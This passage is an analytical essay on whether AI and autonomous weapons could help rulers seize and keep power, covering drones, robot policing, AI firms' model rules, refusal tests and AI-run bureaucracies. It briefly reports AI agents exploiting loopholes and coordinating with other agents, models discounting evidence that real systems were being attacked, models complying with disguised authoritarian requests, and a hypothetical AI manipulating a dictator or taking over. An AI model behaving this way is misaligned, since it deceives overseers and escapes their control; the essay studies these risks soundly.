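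Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot near the target, so software in some drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. By those figures, the same crews could hit at least three and a half times as many targets. But a person still chose each target, and a crew ordered to attack its own capital could refuse.

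In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had used only flying drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, with no infantry at the scene. People controlled the machines remotely. Remote control protects operators from danger, and may also make it easier for them to fire on people they would not shoot face to face, but it still requires a human operator.

The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and an internal memo of 30 November 2026 set 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The plan does not establish that the drones will be as independent as the command's name suggests, since a command can buy and direct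 thousands of drones while people still approve every strike.

Robots that could do a soldier's work on the ground are further behind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a trial in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

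A production line is orderly, and nobody there is trying to push the robot over. Even 96 per cent would be a poor score for a job with many steps. If entering a flat and arresting someone took 20 actions, and a robot got each right with probability 0.96, independently of the others, it would complete the whole job less than half the time:

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

Cost may be a smaller obstacle than the robots' lack of skill. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $1 an hour, 10,000 robots working day and night would cost about $88 million a year, which most dictators could afford.

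### Clearing a square and running a city

Police forces have used machines mostly to watch people, but in 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let officers use remote-controlled robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later.

Killing from a distance is much easier to automate than policing. A drone that attacks people in a square needs to fly, recognise a human shape and fire. A police officer has to talk to witnesses, search a flat, distinguish the suspect from his brother, and bring the suspect in alive because the regime wants to know who his friends are. The officer also has to avoid enraging the neighbourhood.

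James Quinlivan of RAND found in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that forces restoring order among hostile populations had often needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, a city of five million would need 100,000. A ruler might be able to clear the city's main square with drones in an hour, but would have to keep control of the whole city for years.

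Partial automation could still greatly reduce the number of people a ruler needs. If machines took over the patrols, checkpoints and guard duty that made up 80 per cent of the work, the same city would need 20,000 people instead of 100,000. A ruler who could trust only 20,000 would then have enough, even without replacing any interrogators or detectives.

Shooting unarmed people of their own country is the order soldiers are most likely to refuse, and also the one closest to being automated. In Iran in January 2026, two days of shooting largely ended the protests, and most of the arrests came later. A regime in that position might need machines only for the shooting, because police who would never fire into a crowd may be willing to make arrests once the streets are quiet. The third premise is therefore false for policing in late 2026, but much closer to true for a massacre.

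### Would machines obey?

The fourth premise depends partly on engineering and partly on what governments choose to build. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for using them legally. Forethought points out that a machine army would be safer if it sometimes refused orders that a commander insisted were legal, but that generals may not want weapons that can refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and nobody has settled whose interpretation a machine should follow. A war would add pressure to deploy the machines before anyone had resolved these questions.

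Some lawyers want AI to be designed to obey the law. O'Keefe et al. (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for government AI agents that aren't designed this way, and argue in *Law-Following AI* that such agents might be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders. Their proposal would restrain a president who wanted to break the constitution, but it would do little against a sitting dictator, who can have the law rewritten before he gives the order.

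Machines could also disobey because they have goals nobody intended. Davidson says on the AXRP podcast that a president who knew his AI had such goals would be unwise to give it a robot army. He worries more about a president who wrongly believes his AI is loyal. That president's coup could succeed, and the AI could later remove him.

### Copies of one system

In the example of a crackdown that needs 20 units, the ruler was much more likely to succeed if the units all decided alike than if each decided separately. Copies of one AI system, with the same training and instructions, would tend to decide alike. One unit's refusal could not spread to the others, because they would already have refused too or would have no inclination to.

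In practice, copies of the same AI may judge the same order differently because they see different things. One may see a crowd throwing stones while another, two streets away, sees families with children.

A ruler could also learn more in advance about AI copies than about human officers. An officer may report a plotter who approaches him, but a machine the plotter controls may not. Forethought notes that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. But the way a system behaves in a test can be a poor guide to how it will behave in the real world. In the accidental break-ins of 2026, Claude models discounted evidence that the computers they were attacking were real.

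Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. How well this works depends on how many units a plotter needs. Suppose each system has been trained to refuse illegal orders and has only a 5 per cent chance of obeying one. The table compares 20 units that all run one system with 20 units split among four systems that decide independently.

| | One system in all 20 units | Four systems, five units each |
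|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting at least 15 units | 5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of getting at least 5 units | 5% | 19% |

Using several suppliers makes a plot about a hundred times less likely to succeed if the plotter needs most of the army, but almost four times more likely if he needs only five units, because he has four chances of finding a system that obeys. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with about 10 per cent of the machines if the rest did nothing. Variety therefore protects a country only if people, or the machines that refuse, obstruct the machines that obey.

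### What AI companies tell their models

The largest AI companies' published rules are mostly about what their models should refuse to do. Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. It wants Claude to refuse to help with them, even at Anthropic's request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic's examples of illegitimate acts include planning a coup and indefinitely postponing required elections.

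In less blatant cases, Claude is supposed to judge whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, Anthropic wants it to suspect that someone has manipulated it.

These rules have two gaps. Anthropic wrote them for the models it offers for general use, so a specialised military model might follow different rules. Their absolute prohibitions also forbid Claude to help with a seizure of power but do not require it to prevent one. Anthropic has reason to limit them this way, because a model that intervened whenever it suspected a crime could do great harm by mistake. But an army of machines that followed such rules might do nothing while a few obedient units took the capital.

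OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance and crimes against humanity. But OpenAI is more reluctant than Anthropic to rely on a model's own judgement. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why OpenAI does not train models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* accepts that AI can concentrate state power and reduce human judgement in important decisions, but leaves it to accountable democratic institutions to set the limits on government use.

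The disagreement became public in early 2026, when Amodei refused to let the US government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* recounts that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth's objection has some force, because voters did not choose Anthropic's managers. But leaving the limits to democratic institutions is risky, because a would-be dictator attacks those institutions first, and a refusal by the machines would be most valuable after the institutions had failed.

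### Tests of whether models refuse

Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, tested five leading models in March 2026. He wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian regimes, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation, and presented them at six levels of difficulty. A model passed if it refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part of the request.

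When Hall asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 per cent. All five became more compliant when he used milder language. At the hardest level, where the harmful purpose was visible but the request itself looked like routine work, they complied almost every time.

Other AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. He also tested assistants that write text and code, and AI that controls weapons may behave differently. The weakness at the hardest level is still worrying for soldiers' work, because rulers staging a coup usually tell the troops they send that it is an exercise or a security operation. Human soldiers have often found out the truth only on arrival.

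Training can improve the results. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic had begun to train and test its models on his scenarios, and that Opus 4.8 had improved. Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance, because a model may learn to handle familiar cases without getting better at unfamiliar ones. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes a later run with 20 models, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

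A dictator can choose which model to use, so the most obedient model matters more than the average one. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, though it is much less capable than Fable 5, and a government with engineers can retrain a better open model to comply. Hall accepts that the head of a leading laboratory or a powerful official can always get around a model's guardrails. Companies' rules are therefore most useful against users who depend on a company's service and cannot change the model, such as a plotter in a ministry or an army that rents its AI.

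### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, at a conference in Geneva, they agreed to start developing such rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

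Even a binding text might not protect protesters. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers civil wars and wars between states but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Governments could agree to give the new rules a wider scope. Otherwise the rules might resemble the law on tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans as a weapon of war but allows police to use on their own citizens.

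### Force without acceptance

Even if all four premises were true and one person controlled enough obedient machines to take a capital, critics could still object that a coup needs more than force. The new ruler would control little beyond the buildings he had seized unless officials, business owners and ordinary workers treated him as the government.

Germany had such a coup in March 1920. About 5,000 troops marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, as chancellor. The regular army did not stop them. But millions of workers went on strike, many senior officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Davidson acknowledges the same problem on AXRP, citing a military government in Ghana that grew so unpopular across society that it handed power back.

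Rulers can depend less on public acceptance when their soldiers are determined. After Myanmar's generals took power in February 2021, hundreds of thousands of teachers, doctors, bank clerks and railway workers stopped work. Soldiers shot protesters, and the generals lost much of the country in the civil war that followed. Four years after the coup, they still held the capital and the largest cities. An army of machines that did not tire, defect or need recruits could presumably have held more territory.

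Obedient machines might also be enough on their own to make people accept a new regime. People often go along with one because they expect everyone else to, and Davidson argues that few will resist once it is clear who controls all the force. He doubts that a president with a loyal robot army would need to shoot many people. The president could ignore one court ruling, then another, and use the machines to send protesters home, until nobody expected the law to stop him. The president would have good reason to keep violence low, since it is easier to rule people who regard their ruler as legitimate.

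Davidson's other reply is that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate, so a strike like the one against Kapp would no longer work. AI would have to do much more for this to be true than for the rest of the argument. Armed machines could have guarded the central bank in Berlin or threatened its staff, but Kapp also needed somebody to run it.

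## Could AI replace officials and workers, and on whom would the ruler then depend?

Wolfgang Kapp's coup of 1920 failed largely because officials, bankers and workers would not do their jobs for him. A ruler with an army of machines would still need people to collect taxes and run the ministries and power stations, and those people could cheat him, ignore him or help his rivals. AI might be able to do much of their work too.

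### Able traitors and loyal fools

Dictators have often protected themselves by promoting people they trust over people who are good at the job. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, because able subordinates are more dangerous to a ruler. In June 1937 Stalin executed Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the Red Army's leading thinker on modern war, on invented charges of treason. He kept Kliment Voroshilov, a friend from the civil war, as defence commissar. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, it lost about 127,000 men in just over three months, roughly five times as many as the Finns lost. The lack of experienced officers contributed to the losses, as did deep snow and overconfidence. Stalin replaced Voroshilov in May 1940.

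In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why ability can make a subordinate disloyal. In their model, a ruler's enemies try to win over his vizier, or chief minister. An able vizier is better at judging which enemies are strong enough to defeat the ruler, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal.

For example, suppose the vizier's post is worth 60 to him, joining a successful plot is worth 100, and joining a failed one is worth 0 because the ruler will kill him. Half of all plots are strong enough to succeed with his help. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones would get 50 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. An able vizier refuses the weak plots and joins the strong ones. The ruler could keep him loyal by making the post worth 100, but that is expensive.

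*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another explanation, in which subordinates choose how much effort to put into keeping the dictator in power. An able official has less reason to make that effort, because the next ruler will probably want to employ him too.

Some dictators manage to work with able people. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model in which the ruler's deputy may seize power himself. An incompetent ruler does best with no deputy, like Idi Amin of Uganda, who often served as his own defence minister. Most rulers choose someone of middling talent, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Only a very competent ruler can safely appoint a brilliant deputy, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. The model also predicts that rulers will share less power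 when office is more lucrative, because a deputy then has more to gain from a coup. AI that made a state much richer could therefore make its officials more dangerous to the ruler.

### Watching officials

In an autumn 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI to escape the trade-off by watching their subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

Good surveillance would let a ruler employ the able vizier without paying him more. If it had a more than 40 per cent chance of exposing him before the plot began, even a strong plot would be worth less than 60 to him, and he would stay loyal.

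China has tried to watch its officials in this way. *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (Chen, 2019) describes a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's internal inspectors. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, or a relative bidding for a government contract. If it estimated a high enough chance of corruption, it alerted the authorities. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received the road the government had paid for.

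Between 2012 and early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 government employees for embezzlement, nepotism and other misconduct. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment, but several local governments in Hunan province still switched the system off. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for them to tolerate.

Zero Trust does not seem to have been unusually effective, though. It ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of the country. If those places had 1 per cent of China's roughly 50 million public employees, it caught fewer than 2 per cent of the employees there in up to seven years. Over much the same period, Xi Jinping's wider campaign disciplined about 1.4 million officials and party members, a number equal to nearly 3 per cent of all public employees. Local officials may have disliked Zero Trust for other reasons. One of its researchers told Chen that the system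 was not very good at explaining its conclusions, and some officials questioned whether a machine had any legal right to see their records.

The people under surveillance controlled the data and, in some places, could switch the system off. The researchers had chosen poor and remote areas to avoid provoking powerful bureaucrats. A national leader could probably overcome such resistance if he cared enough. A party inspector in Jiangxi province said officials did not want to hand over their data but usually did so "with a bit of pressure".

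The Chinese government has since returned to the idea with better tools. Stefanie Kam, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes how inspectors used the language model DeepSeek to trace bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, which would have taken three months by hand. Eight government agencies have also called for using AI to look for bid-rigging in public tenders, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

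Many dictators, however, let officials steal because the proceeds help keep them loyal, as La Boétie noticed. A ruler who punished every theft would have to find another way to pay his supporters. He might prefer to keep the evidence and use it only against officials who oppose him.

AI could also expose honest officials who resist their leaders. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they do or think. AI is making officials easier to observe by combining records that used to sit in separate systems. A tax official who delays an audit of an opposition newspaper looks like any other overworked official, but software that compared thousands of files might find that this official takes 40 days on audits of the government's critics and 10 on all others.

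The official could respond by taking 40 days over every file. That would hide his motive, but it would look like incompetence, for which the ruler could also dismiss him. The soldiers who moved slowly in Seoul in December 2024 also relied on their motive being unclear, and a commander with a live record of each man's position and orders would have found it easier to see who was stalling. Nagawa wants new legal protection for civil servants, which would help in a democracy whose courts still work.

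### Replacing officials

In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a live news programme on Russian state television with an anti-war sign. A machine could not protest in this way. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are not real people. One advantage she gives, quoted by Gunitsky, is that "the police won't search their homes".

Some governments have talked about going much further. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates said that AI agents would be doing half of the federal government's work on their own within two years. The Russian statement was a prediction rather than a plan, and the Emirati deadline has not arrived. Even if AI does take over half of a government's work, that half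 may be mostly routine paperwork, with people still making most of the important decisions.

Replacing the clerks who renew driving licences would not make a ruler safer, because they are no threat to him. In Svolik's count, insiders removed 205 dictators, and most of these insiders had troops or political followers. Such people are the hardest to replace with AI, because a defence minister, for example, will not willingly help to install the system that takes over his job.

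Automating clerks' work could still make a minister less dangerous to the ruler, even if the minister keeps his post. A minister with 10,000 clerks can tell them to stop work, or to follow his orders and ignore the ruler's. If software does their work and the ruler controls the software, the minister has nobody to give those orders to.

### Engineers whose work the ruler can't check

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this would free a ruler from unreliable people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and their work is too technical for him to judge. Instead of a large bureaucracy, he would depend on a much smaller group that he understands less well. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and auctioned the throne in AD 193.

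The engineers' power would come from controlling what the ruler sees. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In future, software may sort intercepted calls and camera images before anyone in the palace sees them. An engineer who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the warnings by a few hours and blame a software fault.

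This danger is serious, but how much the engineers could demand depends more on how easily the ruler could replace them than on how few they are. In the selectorate model, a ruler may have to spend his whole treasury on supporters nobody can replace, but far less on supporters he picks from a large pool.

Russia's government has tried hard to keep a large pool of engineers. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it let them defer conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their companies from taxes. It later excused them from mobilisation. Gunitsky sees these favours as a sign that the regime depends on engineers, since it can't know in advance which ones it will need. But the favours also reduce that dependence, because a government with thousands of qualified people to choose from can dismiss any one of them.

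Rulers have also coerced experts whose work they did not understand. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev both worked in prison design offices under Stalin, and Tupolev's team produced a successful bomber there. Test flights soon show whether an aircraft works, but if an engineer has quietly made a surveillance system ignore one general's telephone, the ruler sees only that the general has given no cause for concern. The ruler could have rival teams analyse the same data and compare their answers, which would make it harder for one team to deceive him. He could also use a second AI to inspect the engineers' code, but he would then depend on the people who maintained that AI.

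### Foreign suppliers

Most dictators can't build the best AI at home and will have to rent it from abroad. The UAE's largest AI project is a data centre in Abu Dhabi that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Gunitsky points out that much of the infrastructure the country's AI plans depend on will therefore be subject to American law.

The US government showed what that could mean on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company shut the models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company could keep offering its less powerful models, such as Opus 4.8.

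Two weeks later the government relaxed the ban but decided which companies could use the models. OpenAI also agreed to let officials screen users of its own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

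The ban lasted 18 days, as long as the mass protests that brought down Hosni Mubarak. A regime whose police depended on one of the banned models could have been without it for an entire uprising, even though the order had nothing to do with that regime. But the ban did not cover older models, and a sensible ruler would keep a weaker model ready, so his police might have had a worse system rather than none.

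Suppliers can also refuse for their own reasons. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was the closest thing to a test of this. Anthropic was then the only AI company whose models ran on the military's classified systems, so its refusal had practical consequences. But the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and OpenAI soon agreed to provide models for classified work. The conflict also had drawbacks for the government. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute.

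A supplier's refusal therefore has the most effect when no rival offers something similar. The supplier's location also matters. Anthropic could argue with its own government because American courts and newspapers offered it some protection, which a company in Moscow or Beijing would not have. A dictator cannot force a foreign company to supply him, but if it refuses, he can buy from another country.

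He can also download an open-weight model, which is nearly as good and can't be taken back by a supplier. He would then need his own chips and people able to run the model, so he would depend more on local engineers.

Some rulers may prefer to depend on foreigners. Gunitsky compares AI suppliers to the Varangian Guard, the northern Europeans who protected Byzantine emperors, and to the foreign battalion that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor to build in 2011. Foreign guards have few local allies and no claim to the throne. An engineer in California is similarly unlikely to join a plot against a Gulf ruler, though the US government might be able to switch off the ruler's computers.

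### If the AI maintains itself

The argument about engineers assumes that AI can't run itself. Gunitsky expects this to remain true "for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI would soon be fully autonomous. If the researcher is right, the ruler would depend on the engineers only temporarily, because they would have little to withhold once a system could find its own faults and train its own successor. The ruler would still need electricity and replacement chips, though a large stock of chips might last for years.

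The ruler would then depend on the AI. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at four in the morning to report that the defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator will die if he ignores a true warning, but if he believes every warning, the system controls him, because he will kill whomever it names. Harari compares the system to Sejanus, the Roman commander who controlled what news reached the emperor Tiberius. He thinks AI could gain power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only one person.

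Accidental errors would be a smaller problem when AI monitors the ruler's inner circle than when it monitors a whole population. If one of the 100 people closest to him is plotting, a test that is 99 per cent accurate should flag the plotter and, on average, about one innocent person. A ruler as ruthless as Stalin would readily accept that error. But past accuracy can't protect him from a system that gives true warnings for years and then a false one when it matters. He could check the warnings with a second AI, but that helps only if the two don't share the same fault.

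Harari's story requires an AI with aims of its own. The evidence from 2026 supports a more modest worry that AI agents do not reliably stay within their instructions. Schneier (2026) discusses a technical report on tests in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Schneier read the testers' instructions and concluded that the agents had "behaved like a genie", finding loopholes without breaking any rules.

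A dictator could easily give an order with loopholes. If he told an AI system to halve the number of complaints about the police, it might make the complaint form harder to find. Officials have long met rulers' targets in this way. AI would not remove the problem and might make it worse, because a more capable system will find loopholes its owner has not thought of. Rulers could then face a new form of the loyalty-competence trade-off, and prefer a weaker AI they can test to a stronger one they can't.

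Other writers disagree about how far such a loss of control could go. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks rogue AI is unlikely to overthrow governments by military force, but considers poorly controlled AI in armed forces a large and present danger. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, expects governments to lose control more gradually, as they build AI into their basic work until it is very hard to remove. He argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies. Veitch, a legal scholar, is mainly concerned with whether AI can be answerable to the law. That would not trouble a dictator much, but the difficulty of removing AI would. If a government replaced its 20,000 tax officials with software and came to distrust it five years later, it would have no one left who knew how to collect taxes by hand.

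### Rulers who need no taxpayers

Rulers also depend on people who do not work for the state, because their labour pays for it. *Authoritarian Institutions* (Egorov and Sonin, 2024) reviews a theory that this dependence has sometimes led rulers to give up power. A merchant who expects the king to seize his profits won't invest much. The king would gain if the merchant believed a promise to leave the profits alone, but nobody can hold the king to it. Sharing power with people like the merchant makes the promise believable, and the king can then take a smaller share of a larger economy. In England after 1688, for instance, the crown gave Parliament authority over the standing army, which made property safer.

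Fear of revolt can also lead rulers to share power. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that rich elites extended the vote because the poor might otherwise have revolted, and would not have believed a promise of future help. Egorov and Sonin add that many dictators make no concessions, even when concessions would benefit them, because they fear that a small one will lead to their removal.

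AI could change this calculation without making people any less productive. Suppose a country produces 100 a year if people fear confiscation and 200 if they have rights. The ruler takes 40 in the first case and 50 in the second, but granting rights brings a 5 per cent chance that he loses everything. He compares

no rights: 40

rights: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

and grants them. Now add machines that earn the state 300 a year, whatever its people do:

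no rights: 40 + 300 = 340

rights: 0.95 × 350 = 332.5

He now refuses, because he has much more to lose.

The theory does not apply to every kind of work. Stalin needed miners and loggers, but he used prisoners, and Leopold II's agents in the Congo took hostages to make villagers collect rubber. Workers have gained rights more easily when force was a poor way to get good work out of them, as it often is with skilled work. A guard can see whether a prisoner is digging, but not whether an accountant or an inventor is doing his best. AI is replacing office work sooner than digging, so it may first remove the need for the people who have been hardest to coerce.

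### The example of oil

Some countries already have large incomes that require little work from most of their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross analyzed data from 113 countries for 1971 to 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that rulers can use oil money to keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say in government, and to pay for stronger security forces.

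Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that the oil-rich countries might have been dictatorships anyway. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself as its income from oil and minerals rose or fell. They found no general tendency for this income to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. When they examined the years after about 1980 separately, they found that oil did hinder democracy.

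If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters greatly who receives the profits from AI. A dictator who rents AI from an American company is like an oil state in 1950, with most of the profit going abroad. A government that owns its AI industry could be more like Saudi Arabia after nationalisation. It also matters what kind of government is in place when the money arrives. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one.

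Oil states also suggest that rulers may keep paying people they don't need. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, wages and benefits. The kingdom did not rely on its citizens' taxes, but the king had reason to fear their anger. Foreign workers do much of the labour in the Gulf but have far less political influence than citizens, partly because governments can deport them.

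A ruler who replaced enforcers with machines could stop fearing them as well as needing them. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) makes this argument using selectorate theory. Leaders with free resources, such as oil, already find it easier to keep their supporters happy. If they could also repress those supporters cheaply and reliably with machines, they might not have to reward them at all. Oil alone has never made this possible, because leaders still have to pay soldiers to do the repressing.

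### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to every kind of society. It argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, much of that money would go elsewhere. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

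Nobody has to plan this outcome. Companies that keep human staff may lose business to competitors that replace them with AI, and young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner. The companies that profit could use their money to influence laws and public opinion. National income might grow quickly throughout, so many people might not notice that they were losing influence.

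Earlier machines also replaced much human labour, and most workers eventually found other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may become better than people at nearly all mental work. Their argument depends on that forecast, and physical work may take longer to automate.

Pensioners are a harder case for their view. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive a large share of public spending because they vote in large numbers. So people can have political power without being economically useful, at least while elections decide who governs. But pensioners won their votes and benefits in societies that needed workers, and most of them used to be workers. A dictator's subjects would be trying to win rights for the first time, from a ruler who needed them less each year.

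AI might displace the ruler too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could come to work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise closely. If a dictator let AI run his ministries, economy and police, the state would no longer need his work either. He might still sign the orders, as Japan's emperors did for centuries while the shoguns governed.

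## Could AI make a dictatorship last indefinitely?

Most dictatorships have been short. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that from 1946 to 2000 the typical one lasted about ten years. Coups ended roughly a third of the 198 that fell in that period, and protests ended 16 per cent. Of the 44 that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, by the same researchers, counts another 19 that lost power through elections, although *Digital Repression in Autocracies* attributes equal shares to elections and protests. Many of those elections followed mass protests, so the two causes are hard to separate. Others fell in different ways, as Saddam Hussein's regime did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

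A regime can also outlive its ruler. When assassins killed Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and little else changed. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) examined 280 dictatorships and found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another dictatorship.

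After the Cold War, rulers who had held power for at least 20 years most often left office by dying (31 per cent), according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) in *After Putin*. Revolts removed 24 per cent and coups 10 per cent. A dictator's death in office rarely ends the regime. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2012, and that the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases. Guinea was an exception. Sékou Touré died in March 1984 after 26 years in power, and the army took over about a week later.

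### Longer rule since 2000

Since 2000 the typical dictatorship has lasted almost 25 years, and Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright think digital repression is part of the reason. They scored each regime on how much it censored, monitored and shut down the internet and social media. The usual risk of collapse in a given year was 3.7 per cent, and it was about 1.3 percentage points lower for a regime one unit higher on their scale. If those risks stayed constant, regimes would last about 27 years on average at the usual risk and about 42 at the lower one.

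This is a correlation, and a fragile one. Frantz and colleagues found that when the same regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse barely changed. The difference between regimes was also no longer statistically significant under two other standard methods. Tunisia had the third-highest average score in the study, and protesters overthrew its ruler in January 2011.

Strong police forces could explain much of the pattern. USIP's *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021) argues that digital tools can transform a government's control in countries with capable security agencies, such as China and Russia, but do less in countries that lack disciplined forces, such as Uganda. A state with good secret police is likely to use more surveillance software, and would probably survive longer even without it. Frantz and colleagues allowed for national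 wealth and digital skills in their main comparison, but not for the quality of the police.

The period the data cover is also a problem. A regime that was 25 years old in 2005 had spent most of its life without social media. The end of the Cold War had brought down many weak dictatorships, so those that survived to 2000 were probably more durable than average. The data end in 2017, before the language models that now make it cheap to read everyone's messages.

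### Caplan on succession and foreign example

Hitler's regime lasted 12 years, and both the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter published in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan considered totalitarian rule lasting much longer. In extracts on the economics site Econlib (2005), he asks whether such rule is short-lived by nature or whether the world has been lucky.

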